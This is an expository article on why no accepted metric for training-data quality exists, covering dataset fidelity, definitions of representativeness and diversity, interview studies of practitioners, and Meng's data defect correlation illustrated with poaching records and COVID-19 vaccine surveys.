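# Measuring the quality of training data: why no accepted metric exists, and how well a dataset's fidelity to reality can be measured

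## What it means to measure a dataset instead of a model

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. The examples, which might be photographs, medical records, sentences or a ranger's patrol notes, make up a dataset. Usually each example has a label, which is the answer the model should give. If the labels come from a fixed list of categories, each category is called a class. A spam filter has two classes, spam and not spam. Developers usually fit the model to one part of the dataset, the training set, and check its answers on the other part, the test set, which they keep out of training.

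Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a model with 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 80%. The score misleads when one class is rare. With a million negative examples and ten positive ones, a model that always answers "negative" is 99.999% accurate and useless, and Google advises against accuracy for such lopsided data. F1 is a common alternative. It combines precision (P), the share of the model's positive answers that are right, with recall (R), the share of the true positives that the model finds:

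$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either part is low.

Both scores measure goodness-of-fit, which is how well a model predicts data drawn from the same dataset. Goodness-of-data is how well the dataset represents its target population, the part of the world it stands for, including the cases nobody recorded. It depends only on the dataset and the world, so it can be defined without reference to a model.

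### Why a high test score can sit on top of a bad dataset

The usual interpretation of a test score assumes that the test examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, an assumption that *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets out formally. Splitting a dataset at random more or less guarantees that the training and test sets have the same distribution. The test score then estimates how the model will do on more data from the same source. If the source leaves out some kind of case, both sets lack it, and the omission does not affect the score.

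*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), an interview study of AI practitioners, illustrates this with a hypothetical model that predicts whether a place is a target for wildlife poaching. If its developers train it on past incidents and test it on incidents they held back, it could fit a narrow slice of the data perfectly and fail everywhere else. Something close to this happened to one interviewee's team in India. The team deployed a model of likely poaching locations, patrollers disputed its predictions, and it turned out that most of the attacks were not in the data.

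O'Kelly, Rowcliffe and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental estimation of snare detectability for robust threat monitoring*, ran a field experiment in eastern Cambodia to measure how many snares patrols miss. Their teams set dummy snares of plastic string, 115 single snares or lines of snares in all, across 22 plots of one square kilometre. Two other teams then searched each plot independently. The team leaders had tried to recruit villagers with experience of snaring. A single search found a given snare only about 20% of the time, and both teams missed 80 of the 115. Milner-Gulland, Beale and colleagues (2020), in *Experimentally assessing the effect of search effort on snare detectability*, also estimated 20% for about an hour's search, with a 95% confidence interval of 15 to 25%.

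Imagine a park of 1,000 grid cells, 100 of which contain snares. At that rate, the rangers find 20 snares, all in the 20 cells nearest their posts, and enter "no poaching" for the other 980 cells. A model that has distance from a ranger post among its inputs can reproduce these entries exactly, even on a held-out fifth of the cells, for an accuracy of 100% and an F1 of 1. Against the actual snares, its precision is still perfect, but its recall is 20% and its F1 is 0.33. Its accuracy is 92%, which again shows how little accuracy is worth here. If a second model flagged exactly the 100 cells with snares, scoring it against the rangers' entries would count 80 of its correct warnings as false alarms.

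| Model | F1 against the rangers' entries | F1 against the actual snares |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the entries | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Flags every snare | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The test ranks the two models in the wrong order, and a bigger test set from the same patrols would only make that order look more certain.

The gaps are also uneven. In the Cambodian experiment, searchers found 22 of 57 snares in evergreen forest and 13 of 58 in mixed forest. Someone who had only these finds would conclude that evergreen plots held twice as many snares as mixed ones (2.2 per plot against 1.1), but the actual averages were 5.7 and 4.8.

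One response is to build the missing cases into the model. Kong, Wang and colleagues do this in *Generative AI Against Poaching* (2025) for ranger records from two national parks in Uganda. They describe the records as full of false negatives and skewed by patrol routes. Let *r* be the probability that a cell contains poaching activity, and *p* the probability that a visit would detect it if it were there. The chance that one visit produces an empty record is (1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *p*), because either the cell is empty or the rangers missed the activity. In the made-up park *r* is 0.1 and *p* averages 0.2, so the chance is 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98. About 8% of the "no poaching" entries (0.08 out of 0.98) are therefore wrong, which matches the 80 wrong entries out of 980.

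The correction depends on an accurate value of *p*, which is hard to get from the records themselves. A textbook method estimates the total number of items from two independent searches of the same ground, by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number of items that both searches found. O'Kelly's teams found 21 snares on the first pass and 25 on the second, with 11 in common, so the formula gives about 48, but there were actually 115. The formula assumes that every snare is equally easy to find, and these were not, since the second pass caught 11 of the 21 snares already found but only 14 of the other 94. O'Kelly and colleagues knew the true number because their own teams had set the snares, but nobody has a complete list of the items an ordinary dataset should contain.

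Data from a second source can at least reveal a problem. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026) tested publicly available models that detect depression from interviews on several outside collections. The models had F1 scores of around 0.95 on their source data but scored low on the outside collections. This is good evidence that the datasets differ in some way that matters, but it doesn't show which of them, if any, faithfully represents depressed people in general.

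### Fidelity, validity and reliability

The vocabulary for these problems comes largely from Aroyo, Lease and colleagues (2021), in *Data Excellence for AI*, a report on a 2020 workshop with over 100 participants. They define fidelity as how well a dataset represents reality, and write that users often assume a dataset represents its phenomenon accurately and comprehensively, when it almost never does. Sambasivan (2021), in *Data Cascades in Machine Learning*, includes both accuracy and comprehensiveness in the definition of fidelity. The two are distinct. In the made-up park, all 20 of the rangers' positive entries are accurate, but they give a very incomplete account of where the snares are.

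Validity is how well the data helps explain things related to the phenomenon, and researchers usually check it by correlating the data with an outside measure. The workshop report gives the example of school grades, which education researchers test against other indicators of how students fare. For snare records, a comparable check might be whether areas with more recorded snares also have more injured animals.

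Reliability is whether the same procedure would yield the same data again, and it covers consistency, replicability and reproducibility. Aroyo and colleagues treat it as an internal aspect of validity. It is the easiest of the three to check because that doesn't require knowing the truth, but for the same reason it is weak evidence that the data match reality. For example, two patrols that walk the same trail can agree on every entry and both miss whatever is fifty metres into the trees.

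Their account of fidelity covers less than the definition does. The examples are of bad ways to split data, such as letting records from one user fall into both the training and the test set. That is a real fault in how developers use a dataset, but fixing it would not add any of the missing snares.

They write, "No standardised metrics exist today for characterising the goodness-of-data." Sambasivan and colleagues make nearly the same statement in the same year, adding that research on such metrics was emerging but had not spread widely in practice. Lora Aroyo and Praveen Paritosh co-wrote both papers, so the two statements are not fully independent. *A Survey on Data Quality Dimensions and Tools for Machine Learning* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2024), by a separate group, lists the lack of standardised metrics among the field's difficulties because it makes approaches hard to compare. It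 also notes that existing terms such as accuracy, correctness and consistency overlap.

### Two older definitions

The disagreement over what data quality means dates back to research on company databases in the 1990s. Two definitions from that period are still in use.

Wang and Strong (1996), in *Beyond accuracy*, define high-quality data as data that are fit for use by the people who consume them. They built their list of qualities from surveys, starting with one of 137 data users that produced 179 attributes. They then mailed questionnaires to 1,500 business-school alumni, asking them to rate the importance of 118 attributes, and received 355 usable replies. They reduced the ratings to twenty dimensions and sorted these into four families, covering intrinsic quality, suitability to the task at hand, clarity of representation, and accessibility. They had considered deriving the list from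 theory but decided against it because a theory of how data goes wrong leaves out what consumers think. They concede that nobody can prove a survey-based list correct or complete from first principles. Their respondents rated "accuracy" and "correct" as the two most important attributes, although fitness for use is sometimes taken as a rival to fidelity.

Wand and Wang (1994), in *Anchoring Data Quality Dimensions in Ontological Foundations*, which appeared in its final form in 1996, took the theoretical road. (The Wang is the same Richard Wang.) They treat a database as a representation of a real-world system. Each has a set of possible states, and recording is a mapping from real-world states to database states. The representation is proper if two conditions hold:

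1. Every possible real-world state maps to at least one database state.
2. No two real-world states map to the same database state, so that a reader can always work back from the record to the world.

A customer database with no room for a foreign address breaks the first condition, so its data is incomplete. A database with one unmarked field for a phone number breaks the second, and its data is ambiguous because home and office numbers look alike. The other two faults in the scheme are database states that correspond to nothing in the world and entries that point to the wrong real-world state. The rangers' "no poaching" entry is ambiguous because it covers both cells without snares and cells with undiscovered snares.

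The phone field also shows that data can meet one definition and fail the other. The single unmarked field is fit for use by a courier who just needs some number to reach the customer on, even though the mapping is ambiguous. If the database instead had separate home and office fields with every entry correct, but was stored on a system the courier couldn't open, the mapping would be proper but the data would be useless to the courier.

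Fidelity belongs with the mapping definition, which looks like the more promising basis for a metric because it does not refer to the data's purpose. But the definition still depends partly on purpose, because Wand and Wang take the requirements of the database as given, and somebody has to decide which differences in the world are worth recording. They also start from the world as the database's users perceive it, so their model leaves out facts that nobody notices. They mention quantitative measures at the end as a possibility but do not develop any. Later machine-learning papers have often defined quality as fitness for purpose instead. Zhou and colleagues, for example, quote both definitions and adopt that one.

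### Three senses of "model-independent"

Researchers who want to score data without using a model's test results often call for a "model-independent" metric. The term covers three different properties, which should have separate names.

A metric is *training-free* if it can be computed without training a model. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026), a paper on driving data, defines a quality metric this way, as a function that takes a dataset and a characteristic, such as diversity, and returns a number. Such metrics can still depend on a model that has already been trained, because many measures of diversity or similarity compare embeddings, the lists of numbers by which such a model represents each item.

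A metric is *model-invariant* if its value stays the same whichever model one picks. *Data Shapley* (2019) lacks this property. It divides a trained model's performance among the training examples, so an example's value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance score and the rest of the data. *LAVA* (Just and Kang, 2023) argues that buyers often have to value data before anyone has chosen an algorithm, and proposes values that don't depend on the algorithm. *KAIROS* (2025) also ignores the algorithm. It scores an example by how much the distance between the training data and a clean validation set would change if the example were given slightly more weight, so the score depends only on the two distributions and the choice of distance. But this approach relies on the validation set being clean. If the validation set for the snare records came from the same patrols, the distance would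 be close to zero even if the records were inaccurate.

A metric is *universally predictive* if a better score means a better result for any model trained on the data. Buyers of data would value this property most, but the evidence for it is poor. *DataPrep-Bench* (2026) compared existing metrics with downstream performance, meaning how well trained models did on the tasks of interest, across six domains. Each metric worked reasonably well in one or two domains but failed in others, where the correlation sometimes changed sign, so that better scores went with worse performance. Model size matters too. In *Curió-Edu 7B* (2025), a language model with 7 billion parameters did better after further training on 20 billion tokens (word fragments) of text selected for educational value than on 100 billion tokens of unselected text. For a smaller model, the unselected text gave slightly better results.

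A metric can have some of these properties without the others. The number of rows in a dataset is training-free and model-invariant, but it predicts little by itself. A diversity score built on ready-made embeddings is training-free, but a different embedding model may give a different score. Training fifty models on each dataset and averaging their results might predict benefit for most other models, but it requires training, and a different set of fifty models would give a different average. Even a metric with all three properties could fail to measure fidelity. If "benefit" means a high score on a test set made from the rangers' entries, the best training data is more of those entries, whether or not they match reality.

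The gap that the 2021 papers described remains. *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, January 2026), a catalogue of metrics for medical data, says that quantitative methods for judging data "remain underdeveloped" compared with the many metrics for models. Developers still commonly infer the quality of the data from the performance of the model, but performance also depends on the model's design and training. More realistic data, with more varied patients and rarer cases, can lower the overall score while making the model more useful in a clinic. *Metric Hub* concludes that medical data needs to be assessed explicitly and independently of any model. This argument supports a training-free metric, but it gives no reason to expect that such a metric would also predict what every model gains from the data.

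## Interviews and literature reviews: how people judge data and what they call representative

Developers have no accepted metric for data, but they still have to decide whether a dataset is good enough to train on. To learn how they do it, Sambasivan and colleagues, whose study supplied the poaching example, interviewed 53 people who build AI for uses where a mistake can hurt someone, such as detecting cancer or landslides. The interviews took place between May and July 2020 and lasted about 75 minutes each. Twenty-three participants worked in or on India, 16 in the US, and 14 in East and West Africa, mostly in Nigeria. The researchers recruited them through developer communities, mailing lists and personal contacts, including referrals from other participants, and stopped once further interviews added little. Two team members read all the material and drafted categories separately, and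 the group then refined these in discussion. The researchers did not calculate how often the two readers agreed, because they regarded the categories as a step in the analysis, not its result.

### How practitioners find out that their data is bad

The study's main concept is the data cascade, a series of compounding events in which a problem with the data causes harm at later stages and leaves the team with a growing amount of repair work. Of the participants, 92% (49 people) had experienced at least one cascade and 45.3% (24 people) had experienced two or more.

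The most common kind of cascade, reported by 54.7% of participants, began when a system trained on tidy data had to work in the physical world. Models that detect eye disease failed when small specks of dust appeared on the images. Traffic cameras stopped detecting violations after the weather moved them slightly. These cascades took the longest to surface, up to two or three years, and almost always surfaced after deployment. Not knowing the field well enough to interpret the data caused problems for 43.4%. One participant, who worked on credit assessment, estimated that 10 to 15% of the insurance decisions used as correct answers were wrong. Conflicting incentives affected 32.1%, often because nurses or patrollers had to collect data on top of their normal jobs. Poor documentation affected 20.8%. A medical robotics team lost four months of data partly because its collaborators had changed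 the format without understanding what it was for.

The participants had no early indicator of these problems. They used accuracy, precision or F1 as a proxy for data quality, although these metrics measure the whole system rather than the dataset. People found documentation faults when they went through the records by hand, often by "chance". Many teams assumed by default that their data was reliable and representative, and mostly consulted experts in the field after a model had gone wrong.

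The 92% is the share of participants who reported a cascade in their own work, not an estimate of how many AI projects have bad data. The researchers relied on these reports because the pandemic prevented them from watching anyone work. Participants worked in fields where data is scarce, and 74% had collected data from scratch. The study had no comparison group, such as developers of advertising systems, to show whether high-stakes work has worse data problems than other work. The figure also counts only faults that somebody noticed, so the four people who reported no cascade may have had better data or faults that nobody had found yet.

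Two interview studies from 2026 suggest that the methods have changed more than the problem has. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations, more than half of them in automotive and other safety-critical work. One engineer described laser scans of roads in which annotators had put lane markings in the wrong place. Automatic checks missed these errors, and there were too many scans for people to inspect. The team therefore trained a model on the labels, ran it over all the data, and reworked the sequences where its answers differed most from the labels. This catches stray mistakes, but if the annotators made the same mistake everywhere, the model would learn it and its answers would match the wrong labels. Gopinath and colleagues call the method circular for this reason.

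Wang, Groth and colleagues (2026), in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, interviewed fourteen people in the European Union, where the AI Act requires representative training data for high-risk systems. Work on data quality in their organisations tended to be reactive and driven by audits. The participants wanted to know which checks would count as sufficient evidence, but this is hard to answer while "representative" has several meanings.

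### What "representative" can mean

The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on the term "representative" in 1979 and 1980, after collecting examples of its use inside and outside science. They found five general notions, plus a sixth use in scientific writing, where the word is a placeholder for a sampling method described later. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022), Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard matched the notions to mathematical measures where they could. They also counted how often each one appeared in papers that introduced new datasets in 2021, 108 from the datasets track of NeurIPS and 32 from the computer-vision conference ICCV. A paper could use several notions.

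| Notion | What one would need to measure | NeurIPS | ICCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | Nothing, because the claim has no content to check | 10 | 2 |
| Miniature (same proportions as the population) | The population's proportions, and their distance from the sample's | 15 | 10 |
| Absence of selective forces | How each case came to be in the data, ideally its probability of selection | 41 | 7 |
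| Typical case | How far the members of a group lie from the case that stands for them | 14 | 4 |
| Coverage | A list of all the relevant kinds of case, and whether each one appears | 66 | 27 |

The notions can conflict. Suppose 1% of the people in a city use wheelchairs, and a team wants data on 200 residents. A miniature of the city would include two wheelchair users. A team that wanted coverage might recruit fifty to have enough to learn from, and a team that wanted typical residents might recruit none. A random draw has no selective forces, but it would miss wheelchair users entirely about 13% of the time (0.99 to the power of 200).

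Coverage was the most popular notion at both conferences. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest that this is partly because a widely used documentation template, *Datasheets for Datasets*, uses geographic coverage as the example in its question about whether a sample is representative. Authors mostly mentioned selective forces to admit a weakness, such as having recruited only students from their own university. An example of the unsupported claim is a set of questions about time, described in its documentation as representative of all possible time-sensitive information because the questions come from long Wikipedia passages.

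The usual measures of coverage are weaker than the notion itself. One of the two that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard propose is Shannon entropy. If *s*ᵢ is the share of the sample in category *i*, out of *k* categories, then

$$C = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i \log s_i$$

Entropy is highest when all the categories are equally common, so it rises with evenness as well as completeness. A sample split equally among three categories scores 1.10. A sample that also includes a fourth, split 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, scores only 0.94, although it covers more categories. The other measure, geometric diversity, represents each item as an arrow in space and calculates the volume that the arrows span. It can compare two samples of the same size, but Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard point out that it doesn't directly indicate how much of the population's variety a sample has captured.

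Absence of selective forces is the hardest notion to check from the data alone, because it concerns how the records were produced. Selection also causes more error when it is related to what is being measured, and the data defect correlation measures that relationship.

### Matching proportions against covering every kind of case

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared miniature and coverage using the records of 195,665 working Californians from a 2018 US Census Bureau survey. They used linear regression to predict the logarithm of a person's income from nine facts about them, including age, race, education and hours worked. In each of five rounds, they held out a fifth of the records for testing and drew samples of 31,306 people from the rest.

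The miniature sample kept the proportions of 54 groups, formed by crossing three age bands, two sexes and nine racial categories. Two other samples were designed for coverage. The density sample gave people with unusual combinations of traits a higher chance of selection. The DPP sample used a determinantal point process, which favours sets of people who differ from one another as much as possible.

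| Sample | Prediction error in California | Racial disparity in predictions | Entropy of race | Distance from population, hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miniature | 0.792 | 0.240 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Density | 0.832 | 0.164 | 1.82 | 3.71 |
| DPP | 0.799 | 0.214 | 1.94 | 1.15 |

The error is the mean squared error. The disparity score covers White people (62.2% of the Californian records) and Native Americans (0.9%), and would be zero if predicted incomes had the same distribution regardless of group. The last column gives the average shift in working hours needed to make the sample's distribution match the population's.

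The miniature predicted Californian incomes almost as well as the full training set did (0.791), with a fifth of the records. The density sample's error was about 5% higher, but its racial disparity was about a third lower. The ranking on error reversed when Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard applied the California models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, where the density sample gave the better model in 41 of the 50 places and performed 4% better on average. Training on Massachusetts instead of California produced a similar reversal.

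The miniature is the better dataset if the target population is California, and the density sample is usually better if it is the rest of the country. Calling either one "representative" without naming the population leaves out the fact that determines which is better.

Of the two coverage samples, the DPP sample has the higher entropy, close to the maximum of 2.20 for nine equal categories, but the density sample reduced the disparity by much more. The higher coverage score did not bring greater fairness, which is often why people want coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard warn that both methods depend on marginalised groups differing from everyone else in the recorded traits, which is not always the case.

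The size of the trade-off probably also depends on the model. Linear regression uses one set of weights for everybody, so changing who is in the sample changes the compromise between common and rare cases. A more flexible model might fit both and lose less accuracy. The experiment also compares samples with the survey's own records, so it cannot be used to check whether people reported their incomes correctly or which people never answered.

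### Who decides which likenesses count

The miniature in this experiment matched the population by design on only three of the nine traits. The other six are working hours and five yes-or-no traits. Matching all nine would raise the number of groups from 54 to 5,184, even with working hours sorted into just three bands. Of these groups, 576 would be for Native Americans, but a proportionate sample of 31,306 people contains only about 280 Native Americans, so most of those 576 groups would have to be empty.

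Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, call the hope that a sample can match its population on every variable at once the "universal representativeness ideal". They find it in the work of Anders Kiær, the Norwegian statistician who first formally proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895. They explain that the ideal is impossible because nobody can check every variable, and the match would also have to hold for every combination of variables. *Sample representation in the social sciences*, a paper in the philosophy of science, defends the more modest standard that a representative sample be balanced on all *relevant* features. This is more achievable, but somebody has to decide which features are relevant.

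Chasalow and Levy illustrate how that can go wrong with *Middletown*, a bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, by Helen and Robert Lynd. The Lynds wanted a city that was as representative as possible of American life but had few Black or foreign-born residents, which they acknowledged was unusual. They then left Black residents out of their results. One table reports how many schoolchildren agreed that the white race was the best on earth, with a note that the figures include no answers from Black children. Newspapers and churches still received the book as a portrait of the country. The Lynds' idea of a representative town came partly from what they thought America ought to look like. Measuring the distance between distributions would not have corrected that, because they had already removed the people who would have made the distance large.

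The word "representative" also has a political sense, in which one person stands for others. Chasalow and Levy use the history of American crop reports to show how this differs from statistical likeness. From the 1860s the US Department of Agriculture relied on volunteers who estimated the harvest in their area. It valued them because they differed from other farmers in being better judges of their neighbours' fields. In the 1920s, after problems with accuracy, the department began asking farmers to report only on their own farms. An exceptional farmer was now a poor choice, because his harvest might be exceptional too. Random sampling eventually solved this problem, but it ended the long relationships through which farmers had taken part in the work. Being in a representative sample gave them no say over what the government did with the numbers.

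Both senses carry authority, so the word appeals to anyone promoting data. In the 1930s and 1940s, George Gallup presented his opinion polls both as scientific cross-sections of the public and as a way to restore the voice of the common man, although the polls also served businesses and political parties.

Machine learning has made the term more ambiguous. Some researchers call a subset "representative" when it summarises a larger dataset well, even if the larger dataset is a poor match for the world. Others use the word for data with equal numbers from each group of users, even though the groups are usually not equal in size in the population. "Representation bias" can mean that a group's share of the data is smaller than its share of the population, or that the two shares match but the group has too little data for a model to learn from. Fixing the second problem means raising the group's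 share of the data above its share of the population. Chasalow and Levy conclude that "representative" usually needs further explanation, and that writers should use it sparingly.

### Claims of diversity

Dataset authors who avoid the word "representative" often write "diverse" instead. *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* (Zhao, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) reviews 135 image and text datasets from papers published up to September 2022. The researchers searched the leading conferences for abstracts that mentioned diversity or bias, then drew the 135 at random from those that introduced new data or labels. Three of the researchers independently coded the same three datasets, discussed their differences and refined their definitions, then divided the other 132 among themselves.

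They found five meanings of diversity. In 58 datasets it meant variety in the content of each item, such as objects, poses or vocabulary. In 26 it meant variety of source, in 18 variety of topic, in 16 variety among the people depicted or described, and in 2 variety among the people who wrote the labels. Dataset creators who meant the same thing by diversity could still measure it differently. JHU-Crowd and MOTSynth are both described as having diverse weather, but one has three weather categories and the other nine.

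Only 52.9% of the datasets came with an explicit reason for wanting diverse data, and 56.3% came with details of quality control. For 74.8%, there was no discussion of the collection method's drawbacks. Of 21 datasets collected directly in the real world, 13 lacked information on where, when and by whom the data were collected, so readers of those papers had no way to check for selective forces.

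For almost half the datasets (48.5%), the evidence offered was the performance of a newly proposed model, much as Sambasivan's interviewees relied on F1. Zhao and colleagues object that performance can improve because the model has found a shortcut. For example, in an early set of questions about pictures, a model could do well by answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a ...", without looking at the picture. Zhao and colleagues instead recommend two checks from the social sciences. The first, convergent validity, is whether different measures of the same property agree, such as whether the dataset also scores as diverse on an established diversity measure. The second, discriminant validity, is whether the measure is unrelated to things it should not depend on.

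These checks are better than unsupported claims, but two datasets can agree closely and still have all the same omissions. Zhao and colleagues selected papers that advertised diversity or bias, so their percentages may not hold for datasets in general.

Later reviews have found no agreed definition. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) notes that papers on diversity still often leave it unclear which definition they use. "Quality" also lacks an agreed definition. Gopinath and colleagues cite earlier interviews with ten dataset practitioners at a single organisation, who considered quality a priority but had no shared definition of it and often judged data by ad hoc inspection. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey of data for language models, groups very different measures under data quality, including readability, document length, another model's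 assessment of each example, and the share of text cut off when developers pack documents into training sequences. A dataset could score well on most of these measures even if its statements were false.

The reviews are good evidence of disagreement about words, which are what the reviewers read, but much weaker evidence about the datasets themselves. Zhao and colleagues' case study, SA-1B, is a collection of 11 million photographs and one of the better documented datasets. Its makers define geographic diversity by country and income level, and they report how many photographs come from each country. They inferred the country from captions, using software that can confuse the US state of Georgia with the country. Zhao and colleagues praise the clarity of the definitions and recommend more validation of the geographic claim. But a dataset can be faithful or misleading however well its paper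 defines its terms. The only way to learn whether the photographs give a fair picture of life in those countries is to compare them with the countries.

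## Statistical theory: how far a sample departs from its population

The closest thing to a general measure of fidelity comes from survey statistics. It applies to any question whose answer is an average over the target population, such as the share of adults who have had a vaccine or the share of photographs that a model labels correctly. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of a dataset's average is always the product of three numbers. One is the data defect correlation, which is the correlation between whether a case is in the dataset and its value on the quantity being averaged, taken across the whole population.

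### Meng's identity

Suppose the target population has *N* members, and *Y*ᵢ is the value for member *i*, say 1 for a vaccinated person and 0 for an unvaccinated one. Let *R*ᵢ be 1 if the dataset includes member *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The dataset has *n* = Σ*R*ᵢ records and covers a fraction *f* = *n*/*N* of the population.

The dataset's average is a ratio of two averages over the whole population (written E):

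$$\bar{Y}_n = \frac{\sum R_i Y_i}{\sum R_i} = \frac{E[RY]}{E[R]}$$

Subtracting the true average, E[*Y*], leaves the covariance of *R* and *Y* in the numerator. The denominator, E[*R*], is just *f*:

$$\bar{Y}_n - \bar{Y}_N = \frac{E[RY] - E[R]\,E[Y]}{E[R]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,Y)}{f}$$

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Call the correlation *ρ* and the standard deviation of *Y* in the population *σ*. Since *R* is only ever 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Substituting these gives the identity:

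$$\bar{Y}_n - \bar{Y}_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

For example, if five of ten people are vaccinated and a survey reaches three of them and one of the others, the survey gives a vaccination rate of 75% when the true rate is 50%. Here *ρ* is 0.41, the square root of 6/4 is 1.22, and *σ* is 0.5. Their product is 0.25, which is the error of 25 percentage points.

Meng calls *σ* the problem difficulty. If everyone had the same value, *σ* would be zero and a single record would be enough. The middle factor represents data quantity and depends only on the share of the population in the dataset. With 250,000 records from a population of 500,000 it equals 1, but with the same number from 255 million people it is about 32. The correlation *ρ* represents data quality. It is positive if high values are more likely to get into the dataset, and negative if low values are.

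The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds for a random sample, a web scrape or hospital records, but it assumes that the recorded values are correct. In the made-up park from the first section, the rangers have an entry for all 1,000 cells, so *N* − *n* is zero and the formula gives an error of zero. But their entries show poaching in 2% of cells, when the true figure is 10%. The data defect correlation therefore accounts for missing cases, which is the comprehensiveness half of fidelity, but not for wrong entries.

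### What random sampling does to the correlation

In a simple random sample, every set of *n* members has the same chance of selection. A textbook formula gives the expected squared error of its average:

$$\frac{1-f}{n} \times \frac{N}{N-1} \times \sigma^2$$

By Meng's identity, the expected squared error is also E[*ρ*²] × (1 − *f*)/*f* × *σ*². Setting the two expressions equal and cancelling gives

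$$E[\rho^2] = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

A typical *ρ* is therefore about 1/√*N*, which is 0.03 in a population of 1,000 and 0.00006 among 255 million American adults. Chance correlations usually shrink in this way as the number of values grows, so two unrelated columns of numbers often look related when each has ten entries but hardly ever when each has a million. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review, describes the 1/√*N* result as the formal sense in which a random design reduces the data defect correlation.

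For a fixed number of respondents, the middle factor of the identity grows roughly as √*N*. Under random sampling *ρ* shrinks at the same rate and the two cancel, which is why a pollster needs about as many respondents for a small country as for a large one. Nothing makes *ρ* shrink when people decide for themselves whether to answer. Dividing the error by the standard error of a random sample of the same size gives

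$$\sqrt{N-1} \times \rho$$

so if *ρ* stays fixed, the error grows with the population when measured in those units. Meng calls this the law of large populations. In a large online survey before the 2016 US presidential election, *ρ* for voting for Donald Trump averaged about −0.005 across the states, because his supporters were less likely to show up in the data. At that value, the error would be about 18 standard errors in California, with 14 million voters, but only about 6 in Oklahoma, with a tenth as many.

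Collecting more responses in the same way doesn't increase the bias, but it shrinks the conventional margin of error, so a wrong answer looks more certain. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

### Three surveys and an official count

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys that asked American adults about COVID-19 vaccination between January and May 2021. The benchmark was the number of first doses that state and local offices had reported to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

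| Survey | Typical size | Where respondents came from | Overestimate, mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users, invited through the news feed | 17 points (14–20) |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Census address list, limited to the roughly 81% of households with a phone or email contact on file | 14 points (11–17) |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A standing panel recruited by post from randomly chosen addresses, with tablets and internet access for those who had none | 4.2 points (1–7) |

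The CDC count is also imperfect because some offices report late. Bradley and colleagues used a version that the CDC had corrected up to 26 May, and the ranges in the table allow for a further 5% error in either direction. The benchmark fell inside the Axios–Ipsos survey's 95% confidence interval in 10 of 11 waves. It fell outside the Household Pulse intervals in almost every wave, and the Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on the chart.

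A small sample does not by itself make a survey accurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the benchmark. They attribute the better result of Axios–Ipsos to its recruitment. About half of the panel members Ipsos approached for a wave responded, so self-selection at that stage may have operated among only about 2,000 people. In the Facebook survey, self-selection may have begun with who among 255 million adults uses Facebook.

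### Effective sample size

The damage is easier to grasp as an effective sample size, which is the size of the simple random sample that would have the same expected squared error. In a large population, a random sample of *m* people has an expected squared error of about *σ*²/*m*. Setting this equal to the squared error from Meng's identity and solving for *m* gives the approximation that appears in *Six Statistical Senses* (2022):

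$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{(1-f)\,\rho^2}$$

For a week of the Facebook survey, *n* is 250,000 and *N* is about 255 million, so *f* is 0.00098. If *ρ* is 0.008, then *ρ*² is 0.000064 and the effective sample size is about 15. If half the population is vaccinated, the corresponding error is 0.008 × 32 × 0.5, or about 13 percentage points. In *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) found nearly the same values in the actual survey, with a median *ρ* of 0.0079 and a median effective size of 15 between early February and mid-May. Bradley and colleagues estimated that the effective size was below 10 in April.

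A correlation of 0.008 is not negligible here, because *ρ* cannot get very large when the dataset covers a tiny share of the population. If half of all adults were vaccinated and *only* vaccinated people had answered the Facebook survey, *ρ* would have been just 0.031. The survey's actual *ρ* was about a quarter of that worst case.

The effective sample size contains no information beyond the error, because the formula reduces to (*σ*/error)². An error of 17 points with *σ* near 0.5 gives an effective sample size of about 9, whether the survey had ten thousand respondents or ten million. It helps convey how bad an error is, but calculating it requires knowing the error.

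### One correlation for each question

Every quantity has its own *ρ*, so the same dataset can be good for one question and bad for another. In the 2016 election survey, the correlations for voting for Trump were almost all negative, while those for voting for Hillary Clinton were centred on zero. They could differ in this way because respondents could also be undecided or prefer a third party. Meng concludes that data quality is always relative to a particular study, because it depends on the study's purpose, the method of analysis and the records the analyst chooses.

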